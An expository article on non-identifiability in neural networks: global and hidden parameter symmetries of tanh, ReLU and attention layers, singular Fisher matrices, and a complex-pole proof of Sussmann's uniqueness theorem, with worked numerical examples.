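# Non-identifiability and parameter symmetries in multilayer neural networks

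## From weights to functions: what identifiability means

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights and biases. Training chooses their values, and with these values the formula computes one definite function from inputs to outputs. But there are usually many other settings of the weights that compute the same function. Identifiability is the question of how far the function alone determines the weights.

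Identifiability matters in practice. Comparing two trained networks weight by weight requires knowing which differences have no effect on the output. Anyone who tries to copy a network by querying it needs to know whether its responses determine its weights. Standard large-sample statistical theory also assumes a degree of identifiability that neural networks do not have.

### A network with two hidden units

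Much of the theory concerns networks with one hidden layer. A hidden unit takes the input x, multiplies it by an incoming weight b, adds a bias c, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. The network multiplies each unit's output by an outgoing weight a, adds up the results and adds an output bias d. With h hidden units this gives

f(x) = d + Σ a_i σ(b_i·x + c_i), i = 1, …, h.

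If the input has several coordinates, b_i is a vector and b_i·x is a dot product. A deep network repeats this construction, using the outputs of each layer of units as inputs to the next.

Two activation functions matter most here. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = (e^z − e^−z)/(e^z + e^−z), is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(0, z), which equals zero for negative z and z otherwise.

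Take a network with one input and two tanh units:

f(x) = 0.5 + 2 tanh(x + 1) − tanh(3x − 2).

At x = 1 the units output tanh(2) ≈ 0.964 and tanh(1) ≈ 0.762, so the network outputs 0.5 + 1.928 − 0.762 = 1.666. A parameter is the full list of a network's weights and biases, seen as one point in a space with p dimensions. Here p = 7, and in the order (a₁, b₁, c₁, a₂, b₂, c₂, d) the parameter is

w = (2, 1, 1, −1, 3, −2, 0.5).

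Now swap the two units, each with all its weights:

w′ = (−1, 3, −2, 2, 1, 1, 0.5).

At x = 1 the network computes 0.5 − 0.762 + 1.928, which is again 1.666. The outputs also match at every other x, because the swap only changes the order of the terms in a sum. Yet w and w′ are different points, about 6.6 apart in the seven-dimensional space. The realization map sends a parameter to the function the network computes with it. It sends w and w′ to the same function, so it is not one-to-one.

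### Equivalence classes and symmetries

The equivalence class of a parameter, which some authors call a fiber, is the set of all parameters of the same architecture that compute the same function. The class of w contains w′ and also parameters with different signs, since negating all three numbers that belong to one unit does not change the function, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The two orders of the units and the four sign patterns give eight parameters, and a theorem Héctor Sussmann published in 1992 implies that there are no others.

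Swapping units leaves the computed function unchanged whatever the weights are. A transformation of the parameter space with this property is called a global symmetry. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, also require the transformation to be continuous and have a continuous inverse. The known global symmetries are permutations and sign flips for tanh networks, and permutations and positive rescalings for ReLU networks. In practice, researchers start from this short list and ask whether any others are possible.

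Sometimes it is. Set a₂ to zero in the example:

u = (2, 1, 1, 0, 3, −2, 0.5).

The second unit now contributes nothing, so changing b₂ from 3 to 4, or to any other value, has no effect on f. At w, changing b₂ from 3 to 4 lowers the output at x = 1 from 1.666 to 1.464. A change of weights like the one at u, which preserves the function at some parameters but is not a global symmetry, is called a hidden symmetry. The term comes from work on ReLU networks, where such changes arise in more ways. The parameter u is also reducible, since a network with one hidden unit could compute its function. A parameter that is not reducible is called irreducible, or minimal.

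A parameter is identifiable if its equivalence class contains only its images under the global symmetries, so w is identifiable and u is not. Statisticians often use the word more strictly. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) calls a model identifiable only if the map from parameters to distributions is one-to-one, and no network with two or more interchangeable hidden units meets this definition. A claim that neural networks are non-identifiable and a theorem that almost all tanh parameters are identifiable can therefore both be correct.

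Many theorems in this area hold for "almost all" or "generic" parameters, meaning all those outside some set of measure zero (a set with no volume). In the example, the parameters with a₂ = 0 form a six-dimensional slice of a seven-dimensional space, so a random draw from any probability density misses the slice with probability one. Each theorem has its own excluded set, and some are strange. In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, Fefferman and Markel study deep tanh networks and assume that no weight or bias is zero and that the biases within a layer differ in absolute value. They also assume that the ratio of two weights leaving the same unit never equals a fraction of integers whose denominator is at most 100 times the width of a layer.

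A set of measure zero may still matter, though, because training does not draw parameters at random. Farrugia-Roberts (2023) makes this point about training in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, and argues that reducible parameters are appealing solutions because they are simple.

For deep ReLU networks, we usually cannot claim even that all generic parameters are identifiable. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that the identifiable parameters contain an open region of the parameter space, but non-identifiable parameters can also fill an open region. Phuong and Lampert had earlier shown, for networks whose layers do not widen, that certain parameters share their function with no other generic parameter except by symmetry. Their theorem still allows a non-generic parameter to have the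 same function. Grillo and Montúfar rule out all other parameters, generic or not, except those related by symmetry.

### Same function, same outputs, same loss

All of these definitions concern equality of functions, meaning that the outputs f(x) agree for every possible input x. For tanh networks, it is enough to check a small open region. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, note that tanh is real analytic (a convergent power series describes it near every point), and two real analytic functions that agree on an open set agree everywhere.

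Agreement on a finite dataset is a much weaker condition. Suppose the data contain only the inputs 0, 1 and 2. Matching the example network's outputs there gives three equations in seven unknowns. The solutions near w form a four-dimensional surface, but no other parameter near w computes the same function on all inputs. Similarly, the ReLU functions 3·max(0, x − 5) and 7·max(0, x − 5) are both zero on any data below 5, but at x = 6 they equal 3 and 7. Vlačić and Bölcskei note in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (2020) that networks with the same input-output map on the training set can still differ in how well they generalize.

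Identifiability from finite data is a separate subject. In *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc ask whether a ReLU network's outputs on a given list of inputs determine its weights among nearby parameters, up to positive rescaling. They derive a necessary condition and a slightly stronger sufficient one, both of which a computer can check by calculating the rank of a matrix. One of their motivations is model theft through queries, where an attacker who has found weights that reproduce every answer so far wants to know whether to send more queries.

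Equality of loss is a weaker condition still. The loss is a single number that measures the gap between a network's outputs and the desired ones, and very different outputs can have the same loss. If the target at some input is 0, outputs of 1 and −1 have the same squared error. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives a more systematic example, a linear network whose training loss depends only on the dot products between its outputs for pairs of inputs. Rotating all the outputs together changes the function but not the loss. Such a rotation is a parameter symmetry under the survey's definition, so a "symmetry" in this literature does not always preserve the function.

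Networks that compute the same function give the same outputs on any dataset, and networks that give the same outputs on a dataset have the same loss on it. The converses do not hold in general. An exception is when two networks both reach zero squared error on a dataset, since both then reproduce every target and their outputs on that dataset agree. Even then, their functions may differ on all other inputs. Finding many parameter settings with the same low loss is therefore not evidence that they compute the same function.

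### Regular and singular models

Statistics approaches the same redundancy through probability. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each parameter. A network becomes one if the observed output y equals the network's output plus random noise. With standard Gaussian noise the density is

p(y | x, w) = (2π)^(−1/2) exp(−(y − f(x, w))²/2),

where f(x, w) is the network's function with its parameter written out. (Without arguments, p remains the number of parameters.) At a given input, two parameters yield the same distribution exactly when they yield the same output, so the statistical question and the question about functions coincide.

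The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the distribution responds to small changes in the parameter. It has p rows and p columns. Its entry for a pair of weights is the average product of the two derivatives of log p(y | x, w) with respect to those weights. For the Gaussian model this simplifies to

I(w) = E[∇f(x, w) ∇f(x, w)ᵀ],

where ∇f lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight and the average E runs over the inputs.

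A model is regular, in the definition that Murfet and colleagues take from the statistician Sumio Watanabe, if it meets two conditions. The map from parameters to distributions is one-to-one, and the Fisher matrix is positive definite at every parameter, that is,

vᵀ I(w) v > 0 for every nonzero vector v.

A model that is not regular is singular. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), Watanabe also defines regularity relative to the true distribution of the data. The true distribution is regular for the model if the set of parameters closest to it, called the true-parameter set W₀, is a single point and the error surface curves upward in every direction there. Familiar tools assume regularity, including the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes a model with p parameters by (p/2) log n, where n is the number of observations. Murfet and colleagues point out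 that the criterion's derivation is invalid for neural networks.

Redundancy breaks the two conditions in different ways. Multiplying the Gaussian formula by a direction v on both sides gives

vᵀ I(w) v = E[(v·∇f(x, w))²].

The right-hand side is the average squared rate at which the output changes as the parameter moves along v. It is zero only if that rate is zero at essentially every input. At u, changing b₂ or c₂ does not change the output, so both derivatives are zero. The corresponding rows and columns of the Fisher matrix therefore contain only zeros, and its rank drops from 7 to 5. The matrix is also singular along any other continuous path of parameters that give the same function, because the output does not change in the direction of the path.

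Isolated copies do not make the matrix singular, because the matrix at w depends only on derivatives at w, and the nearest of the seven other copies is 4.9 away. At the swapped parameter w′, the same derivatives appear in a different order, so the matrix there has the same eigenvalues and is invertible if the one at w is. A finite set of copies violates only the one-to-one condition, and keeping one representative of each equivalence class restores it. Choosing among isolated copies would not remove a flat direction.

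A Fisher matrix can be singular even where there is no path of equivalent parameters. In the model f(x) = w³x, each weight w gives a different function, but the derivative with respect to w, 3w²x, vanishes at w = 0, and so does the Fisher information. In tanh networks with one hidden layer, singularity without such a path does not occur. Fukumizu's *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons* (1995) proved that the Fisher matrix of a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units (tanh up to shift and scale) is singular exactly when some unit is redundant. A unit is redundant if its incoming weights are all zero, its outgoing weights are all zero, or its incoming weights and bias equal another unit's up to a common sign. The theorem assumes that the inputs have a continuous density that is positive everywhere.

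In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weight and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. This global symmetry is continuous, so it creates a flat direction almost everywhere. Murfet and colleagues conclude that the Fisher matrix of a ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial parameter. A ReLU parameter can therefore be identifiable in the sense used here and still have a singular Fisher matrix.

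Statisticians have traditionally regarded identifiability as desirable, but it can prevent a model from capturing a relationship in the data. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, compare logistic regression, which fits a curve σ(α + βx) with σ the logistic function, with a one-unit network γ + δσ(α + βx). For suitable data in which y depends weakly on x through an even function, the best logistic curve in squared error is a constant, so it captures none of the dependence. They prove that any smooth model fails in the same way on some data if it computes a constant function at some parameter, the Fisher matrix is invertible there, nearly equal functions have nearly equal parameters, and some technical conditions hold. The network always beats the best constant if there is any relationship between x and y. It can approximate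 a step of any height, and some step always correlates with the outcome, whereas the logistic curve can only step between 0 and 1. The result concerns the best fit available with unlimited data, and does not establish that training would find it.

### Where the question came from

Robert Hecht-Nielsen drew attention to the permutation symmetry in 1990, and Fefferman and Markel credit him with posing the uniqueness problem, which asks when two networks can have the same output map. One line of work studied transformations of the whole parameter space. In *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* (1993), Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen showed that the permutations and sign flips of a tanh network form a group, and used the group's structure to describe smaller regions of weight space that are sufficient to search.

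Other researchers studied how two parameter settings must be related if they give the same function. Sussmann answered this in 1992 for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Albertini and Sontag, and then Kůrková and Kainen in 1994, extended the result to other activation functions. In 1993, Fefferman and Markel announced a theorem for networks with any number of layers, and Fefferman published the full proof the next year. These theorems assume the function is known exactly and do not cover ReLU networks. Comparable results for deep ReLU networks began to appear only around 2020.

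## Permutation, sign-flip and rescaling symmetries

A hidden unit affects the rest of the network only through the term aσ(b·x + c). If σ satisfies an identity that lets a change in the outgoing weight a cancel a change in b and c for every input and any values of the weights, the network has a global symmetry. Different activation functions satisfy different identities, so the symmetries depend on the choice of σ.

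### Deriving the symmetries from the activation function

Permutation requires only that the units of a layer all apply the same activation function. In a deep network, take one hidden layer and the linear map after it, W₂σ(W₁x + c) + d, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices and σ acts on each coordinate separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the coordinates of a vector. Reordering before σ has the same effect as reordering after it, σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), so

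W₂P⁻¹σ(PW₁x + Pc) + d = W₂σ(W₁x + c) + d.

The new weights are the old ones with the rows of W₁, the biases and the columns of W₂ all put in the same new order. If one unit used tanh and another used ReLU, swapping their weights would change the function.

The sign flip of tanh units, as seen earlier, comes from oddness: tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The logistic sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), is not odd, but it satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Therefore

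aσ(b·x + c) = a − aσ(−b·x − c).

The flip leaves a constant, a, which the output bias can absorb, so the symmetry is (a, b, c, d) → (−a, −b, −c, d + a). Reed and Marks (1999) point out in *Neural Smithing* that in a deep network the same correction goes into the biases of the following layer. Each unit in that layer adds its weight on the flipped unit to its bias. A bias correction doesn't work for ReLU. Because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, negating b and c changes the unit's contribution by a multiple of b·x + c, which varies with the input.

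ReLU has a different property, positive homogeneity: max(0, sz) = s·max(0, z) for every s > 0. It follows that

(a/s)·max(0, sb·x + sc) = a·max(0, b·x + c),

so (b, c, a) → (sb, sc, a/s) is a symmetry for each positive s. The survey by Zhao and colleagues gives the general form. If σ(sz) = s^α σ(z) for some power α, the outgoing weight is divided by s^α instead of s.

The identity activation, σ(z) = z, allows the most freedom. For any invertible h × h matrix G,

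W₂G⁻¹(GW₁x + Gc) = W₂(W₁x + c).

Here G can mix the units with one another, which a nonlinear activation usually rules out. For example, rotating the inputs of two ReLU units by 45 degrees turns the input (0, −1) into approximately (0.71, −0.71). Both units output zero before the rotation, but the first outputs about 0.71 afterwards. No change of outgoing weights can compensate, because the original outputs at this input were all zero.

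*Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant* (2024) describes the remaining symmetries with monomial matrices, which have exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column. Such a matrix reorders the units and multiplies each by a number, which is 1 or −1 for tanh and positive for ReLU. Symmetries can also mix units if the activation does not act on each coordinate separately. For example, networks that multiply a layer's whole vector by a factor that depends only on the vector's length have every rotation as a symmetry.

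### Finite orbits and unbounded curves

The orbit of a parameter is the set of its images under the global symmetries. A tanh network with one hidden layer of h units has h! orderings of the units and 2^h choices of sign, so the orbit has 2^h·h! members. For h = 10 this is 1,024 × 3,628,800 = 3,715,891,200. The count assumes that the images are all different, which is true if no unit has only zero weights and no two units have weights that are equal or exact negatives of each other.

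In a deep network, the symmetries of each hidden layer act independently, so their counts multiply. Two layers of ten tanh units give about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ equivalent parameter settings.

Exchanges and sign flips do not change the sum of the squared weights, so all these copies lie on one sphere around the origin, as *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* notes. The copies of a sigmoid network may lie at different distances from the origin, because its sign flip also changes d. For example, (a, b, c, d) = (2, 1, 1, 0) has squared length 6, and its flipped copy (−2, −1, −1, 2) has squared length 10.

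A training method could search only a region that contains one copy of each network. Reed and Marks cite a test on the two-input exclusive-or problem in which this restriction roughly halved the search time of simulated annealing, a random search method. They see no reason to restrict gradient-based training this way, since it searches locally and all the regions are identical.

Rescaling produces continuous orbits. It takes the ReLU unit (a, b, c) = (2, 1, 1) to (2/s, s, s) for any s > 0, which is (0.02, 100, 100) at s = 100 and (200, 0.01, 0.01) at s = 0.01. The product ab is always 2, so in the plane of a and b the orbit is one branch of a hyperbola, unbounded at both ends. A layer of h units has h independent scale factors, so its orbit under rescaling and permutation together typically consists of h! separate sheets, each with h dimensions.

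A measurement that depends on the weights can change along these curves even though the function stays the same. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu argue in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks* that a property of the function should have the same value at every parameter that computes it. How well a network generalizes is such a property, but common measures of the flatness of a minimum are not, because rescaling changes the curvature of the loss.

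Rescaling by s also divides the derivatives with respect to b and c by s and multiplies the derivative with respect to a by s. One gradient step with the same learning rate from two equivalent parameters therefore generally leads to two different functions.

### The theorem of Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen

In 1993 Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen proved that a tanh network of any depth has no analytic symmetries beyond exchanges of units within a layer, sign flips and combinations of the two. They showed that these symmetries form a product of Weyl groups, which are groups generated by reflections. For one hidden layer of h units, it is the group of signed permutations, which reorder the units and may flip the sign of any of them.

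The word "analytic" excludes transformations that act only at special weight values. For example, one rule for the two-unit network of the previous section adds 1 to b₂ if a₂ = 0 and otherwise changes nothing. This rule is defined on the whole parameter space, is one-to-one and never changes the function. But it is discontinuous, because an arbitrarily small change in a₂ switches it on or off. An analytic transformation cannot switch like this, because its behavior in one small region determines its behavior everywhere. Petzka and colleagues call the excluded transformations situation-dependent and consider them less important in practice, but warn that they can still have effects when the special condition holds approximately.

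For one hidden layer, continuity alone rules out symmetries that apply different combinations of exchanges and sign flips in different regions of parameter space. By Sussmann's theorem, a symmetry must send each irreducible parameter to one of its finitely many copies, so a continuous symmetry can switch combinations only at reducible parameters. But two different combinations would disagree at almost every parameter on the boundary between their regions, so the symmetry would not be continuous there.

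The theorem of Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen does not determine whether two given parameters that produce the same function are related by symmetry. For example, parameters with a₂ = 0 that differ only in b₂ produce the same function but are generally not related by symmetry.

### Choosing one representative per orbit

Two networks are easier to compare if each is first replaced by a standard member of its orbit. Rüger and Ossen published a method for this in 1997, which Farrugia-Roberts summarizes. The method negates the weights of every hidden unit whose bias is negative, then sorts the units of each layer by bias in ascending order. Their paper also extended the theorem of Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen to other sigmoidal activation functions.

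The earlier example was w = (2, 1, 1, −1, 3, −2, 0.5), in the order (a₁, b₁, c₁, a₂, b₂, c₂, d). The second unit has bias −2, so the method negates it to (1, −3, 2). The biases are now 1 and 2, already in order, and the representative is

(2, 1, 1, 1, −3, 2, 0.5).

All eight members of the orbit lead to this same parameter. The method needs an additional rule if a bias is zero or two biases are equal in size. It also fails for networks with redundant units unless a further step removes the redundancy.

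A representative works well for testing whether two networks are equivalent, but less well for measuring how far apart they are. The reading notes *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) suggest that a good choice would give nearby parameters nearby representatives. Flipping signs to make each bias positive does not achieve this. The units (1, 3, 0.01) and (1, 3, −0.01), with the bias last, are 0.02 apart, but this method turns the second into (−1, −3, 0.01), which is about 6.3 away from the first. Researchers who compare trained networks therefore usually search for the permutation of units that brings them closest together.

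### Attention

Attention layers have much larger continuous symmetries. Transformers, the architecture of most current language models, use these layers to combine information from different positions in a text. The text is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), each represented by a vector xᵢ of D numbers. Each of the layer's H heads computes a query W_Q xᵢ and a key W_K xᵢ for every token, both vectors of r numbers. The score of token j for token i is the dot product of query i and key j, divided by a constant.

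The softmax function then converts the scores z₁, z₂, … for token i into positive weights that sum to one:

softmax(z)ⱼ = e^(zⱼ) / Σ e^(zₗ), with the sum over all l.

The head averages the vectors W_V xⱼ with these weights, and an output matrix W_O maps the average back to D numbers. The layer adds up the results of all heads.

There is no activation function between W_Q and W_K, so the argument for linear networks applies. For any invertible r × r matrix S, replace W_Q by SW_Q and W_K by S^−T W_K, where S^−T is the transpose of the inverse. Then

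(SW_Q xᵢ)·(S^−T W_K xⱼ) = (W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ),

so every score stays the same. The value and output matrices have the same kind of freedom, W_V → SW_V and W_O → W_O S⁻¹, with a separate choice of S. The heads can also trade places, each with all four of its matrices, because the layer only adds up their outputs.

For a single attention layer without biases, this list is complete at almost all parameters. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2025 theorem to this effect, which assumes that all the matrices have rank r and that no two heads have the same product W_Qᵀ W_K.

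*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) counts the parameters that the matrix symmetries make redundant. The query and key matrices of one head have 2rD entries, and S has r², so the redundant share is r/(2D), which equals 1/(2H) under the usual choice r = D/H. The share is the same for the value and output matrices. In a layer with D = 768 and 12 heads, 98,304 of the 2,359,296 weights (1 in 24) are redundant, compared with half for a single head of full size.

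Morrow suggests that the reduced redundancy may partly explain why several heads work better than one. But a layer with several heads also computes a different class of functions, as Morrow acknowledges, so better performance alone would not show that the reduced redundancy was responsible.

Rotary position embedding (RoPE), used in some newer designs, reduces this symmetry. It encodes a token's position by dividing the r coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotating each pair by an angle proportional to the position. S must now commute with all these rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. This reduces the number of free dimensions in S from r² to r, for example from 4,096 to 64 when r = 64. Tran and colleagues prove that the resulting list of symmetries is also complete for one layer with RoPE at almost all parameters. The older sinusoidal encoding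 only adds a fixed vector to each token, so it leaves the symmetries unchanged.

With RoPE, the same number of weights has fewer redundant directions, so the functions form a family of higher dimension. This family need not contain all the functions available without RoPE. The size of the symmetry group therefore does not establish Tran and colleagues' conclusion that RoPE represents a strictly larger class of functions, which they offer as a reason for its popularity.

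*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) covers two other common components. In grouped-query attention, several heads share their keys and values, so there is one rescaling per group instead of one per head. The other component, SwiGLU, is a feedforward block that computes

W_d (swish(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x),

where swish is a smooth relative of ReLU and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Swish is neither odd nor homogeneous, but W_u x enters the product linearly. Multiplying a row of W_u by a nonzero number and dividing the matching column of W_d by it therefore has no effect.

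### Softmax and normalization

The symmetries described so far change two sets of weights in opposite ways. Softmax and normalization layers discard information about their inputs, so changing only one set of weights can leave the network's function unchanged.

Adding the same number δ to every input of softmax multiplies the numerator and the denominator by e^δ, which cancels. Many classifiers end with softmax(Wx + c), where W has one row per class. Adding the same vector to every row of W, or the same number to every entry of c, therefore leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

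Some attention implementations add a bias vector to the keys. This adds the same amount, the dot product of the bias with query i, to all of token i's scores, so softmax's shift invariance cancels it. Morrow concludes that the key bias never affects the output. A bias on the values does affect the output, but it only adds a constant vector, because the attention weights sum to one, and the layer's output bias can have the same effect.

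Batch normalization subtracts the batch mean from each unit's input and divides by the batch standard deviation. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by s > 0 multiplies both the centered input and the standard deviation by s, so the result does not change. Subtracting the mean also removes any bias added before the normalization. The orbit of the incoming weights under this rescaling is a ray from the origin, excluding the origin. Layer normalization instead computes the mean and standard deviation over the units of a layer, so all of them must share one factor s. Implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which makes both rescaling invariances approximate.

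### Automated discovery and completeness

Researchers have mostly derived symmetries by hand for each new architecture. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) automates the search by training a separate neural network to transform the weights of the network under study. The training objective penalizes changes in the studied network's output and requires that applying two transformations in a row give the same result as applying their product in the group. It also penalizes transformations that hardly move the weights, since leaving them unchanged would otherwise satisfy the objective perfectly.

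In its first tests, the method recovered known symmetries of a small linear network and a ReLU network with four hidden units. A related method, restricted to simpler transformations, found symmetry groups of up to eight dimensions without the dimension being specified in advance.

The new transformations are data-dependent, so they preserve the outputs only on a chosen batch of inputs. Suppose the batch has k inputs and the hidden layer has more than k units. Changing one unit's incoming weights changes its contribution to the output on each of the k inputs. Adjusting the outgoing weights of k other units can cancel these changes. Finding the adjustments means solving k linear equations in k unknowns, which is possible if the k × k matrix of those units' outputs on the batch is invertible.

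In a small sigmoid network, the learned transformation moved the selected weights by a median of 12% and barely changed the outputs on the batch, but it changed the outputs on new inputs much more. Applied to Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, using a fixed text of 16 tokens, the method moved the selected weights by a median of only 0.069%, and the outputs changed about 129 times less than under random weight changes of similar size.

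These transformations show how much freedom a finite batch leaves in the parameters, but they are not symmetries of the function. The search found no new global symmetries. This is only weak evidence that the known list is complete, because the tests for symmetries that hold on all inputs covered just two small networks whose symmetries were already known.

Whether the known lists of symmetries are complete depends on the architecture. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen's theorem settles the question for analytic symmetries of tanh networks, and the results of Tran and colleagues settle it for a single attention layer at almost all parameters. But a list made layer by layer can miss symmetries that involve several layers.

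Transformers that use RMSNorm can have a rotation symmetry. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotation does not change. If RMSNorm has no separate gain for each coordinate, we can therefore rotate the token vectors throughout the network and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to them, without changing the network's function. Tran and colleagues credit Theus and colleagues with identifying this symmetry in 2025.

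Henry and colleagues proved in 2025 that stacked attention layers without softmax have exactly three kinds of symmetry, a result described in the survey by Zhao and colleagues. One kind moves an invertible matrix from the value weights of one layer into the weights of the next. Henry and colleagues conjecture, with numerical support, that restoring softmax removes only one of the three, a rescaling between the query-key product and the value weights. Tran and colleagues know of no full list of symmetries for complete deep transformers.

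## Why a tanh network's function fixes its weights

Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function and neither has a redundant unit, they differ only by the order of their hidden units and by sign flips.

### The theorem and its four exceptions

A parameter of such a network is reducible (fewer hidden units could compute its function) exactly when at least one of four conditions holds:

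- a_i = 0 for some unit i;
- b_i = 0 for some unit i;
- (b_i, c_i) = (b_j, c_j) for two different units i and j;
- (b_i, c_i) = −(b_j, c_j) for two different units i and j.

Each condition makes a unit redundant. A unit with a_i = 0 contributes nothing, so we can delete it. A unit with b_i = 0 adds the constant a_i tanh(c_i), which the output bias can absorb. Two units with the same incoming weight and bias have the same output, so one unit with outgoing weight a_i + a_j can replace both. If the incoming weights and biases are negatives of each other, the outputs are too, so unit j can replace both with outgoing weight a_j − a_i. For example, 2 tanh(x + 1) + 3 tanh(−x − 1) = −tanh(x + 1).

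Sussmann's theorem applies to parameter vectors that meet none of these conditions. If two such parameter vectors compute the same function, they have the same number of hidden units and the same output bias, and some combination of permutations and sign flips turns one into the other. The theorem doesn't assume that the two networks have the same number of hidden units.

It follows that the four conditions are the only ways to be reducible. Suppose a parameter with h units meets none of them, but a smaller network computes the same function. We can remove redundant units from the smaller network until it meets none of the conditions either. The theorem then implies that the two networks have the same number of units, which is impossible because the smaller one has fewer than h.

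### From equal functions to linear independence

Functions are linearly independent if a weighted sum of them is zero everywhere only when every coefficient is zero. Sussmann's theorem follows from the linear independence of the constant function 1 and the functions tanh(b_i x + c_i), which holds when no b_i is zero and no two pairs (b_i, c_i) are equal or opposite.

To see why, take two networks with one input that meet none of the four conditions and compute the same function. Flip signs so that every incoming weight is positive. Within each network, all the pairs (b, c) are now different. Write the second network's weights with primes and subtract its function from the first:

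(d − d′) + Σ a_i tanh(b_i x + c_i) − Σ a′_j tanh(b′_j x + c′_j) = 0.

If a pair (b, c) occurs in both networks, its two terms combine into one with coefficient a_i − a′_j. A pair that occurs in only one network keeps its coefficient a_i or −a′_j, which is not zero. By linear independence, however, every coefficient must be zero. So every pair occurs in both networks with the same outgoing weight, and d = d′. The two networks therefore have the same units, possibly in a different order.

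Networks with several inputs reduce to this single-input case. On the line x = tv, where v is a fixed vector and t is a number, unit i computes tanh((b_i·v)t + c_i). This reduction works for any v outside a finite set of hyperplanes, where some b_i·v could be zero or two different units could coincide.

### The proof through complex poles

The independence is easier to see if x may be a complex number. On the real line tanh is smooth and bounded, but in the complex plane tanh(z) = sinh(z)/cosh(z) is undefined where cosh(z) = 0, which happens at z = iπ(k + ½) for every integer k. Near each of these points z₀, tanh(z) behaves like 1/(z − z₀). Such a point is called a pole, and the coefficient of 1/(z − z₀), here 1, is its residue.

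A unit tanh(bx + c) therefore has poles at

x = (iπ(k + ½) − c)/b,

each with residue 1/b. For positive b they lie on a vertical line in the complex plane that crosses the real axis at −c/b. They are evenly spaced, π/b apart, and the lowest one above the real axis has height π/(2b). The larger the incoming weight, the closer this pole is to the real axis.

Suppose now that

α₀ + Σ α_i tanh(b_i x + c_i) = 0

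for all real x, where the b_i are positive and the pairs (b_i, c_i) are all different. An analytic function that vanishes on an interval vanishes wherever it extends, so the equation also holds for complex x away from the poles. Let B be the largest of the b_i, and pick a unit i with b_i = B. Its lowest pole above the axis, x₀, has height π/(2B).

No other unit has a pole at x₀. Units with smaller incoming weights have no poles this close to the real axis, and other units with incoming weight B have different biases, so their poles lie on different vertical lines. The other terms therefore stay bounded near x₀, while the term of unit i behaves like (α_i/B)/(x − x₀). If α_i were not zero, the sum would grow without limit near x₀. But the sum is zero, so α_i = 0.

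The same argument removes every unit with incoming weight B. We then repeat it for the largest remaining incoming weight until only the equation α₀ = 0 is left. This proves the linear independence, and therefore Sussmann's theorem.

The proof uses the lowest poles because higher ones can cancel. In tanh(x) − 3 tanh(3x), for example, every pole of tanh(x) is also a pole of tanh(3x). The residues of the two terms at these points are 1 and −3 × ⅓ = −1, so the sum has no pole there. The lowest pole of tanh(3x), at iπ/6, does not cancel because tanh(x) has no pole at that point.

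### Recovering two units from their poles

The same idea gives a way to compute the weights. Take the example network from earlier,

f(x) = 0.5 + 2 tanh(x + 1) − tanh(3x − 2),

and suppose we know the function but not this formula. Extended to complex x, the function has poles on two vertical lines. Above the real axis, the lowest poles on each line are:

| Vertical line | Heights of the lowest poles | Residue |
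|---|---|---|
| real part 0.667 | 0.524, 1.571, 2.618 | −0.333 |
| real part −1 | 1.571, 4.712, 7.854 | 2 |

The lowest pole on a line has height π/(2b), so on the first line b = π/(2 × 0.524) ≈ 3. The line crosses the real axis at −c/b, which gives c = −3 × 0.667 ≈ −2. The residue is a/b, so a = 3 × (−0.333) ≈ −1. In the same way, the second line gives b = 1, c = 1 and a = 2. As x grows, both tanh terms approach 1 and f(x) approaches 1.5, so the output bias is 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5.

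The sign of b and the order of the units were arbitrary choices in this calculation. We took b to be positive, but b = −3, c = 2 and a = 1 would fit the first line equally well. These choices account for all eight parameter settings that compute f.

If two units have their poles on the same vertical line, we identify the unit with the lowest pole above the real axis, subtract it from the function and repeat with the remainder. This requires the residues as well as the pole positions. For example, tanh(3x) and tanh(3x) + 0.5 tanh(x) have the same poles, but their residues at iπ/2 are 1/3 and 5/6, respectively.

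### Whose proof this is

Fefferman and Markel write that Albertini and Sontag's proof for one hidden layer uses complex variables, so the argument above follows the same approach. They cite Sussmann's theorem as another sharp uniqueness result but don't link its proof to complex variables. Fefferman's later proof for deep networks is based on the pattern of poles.

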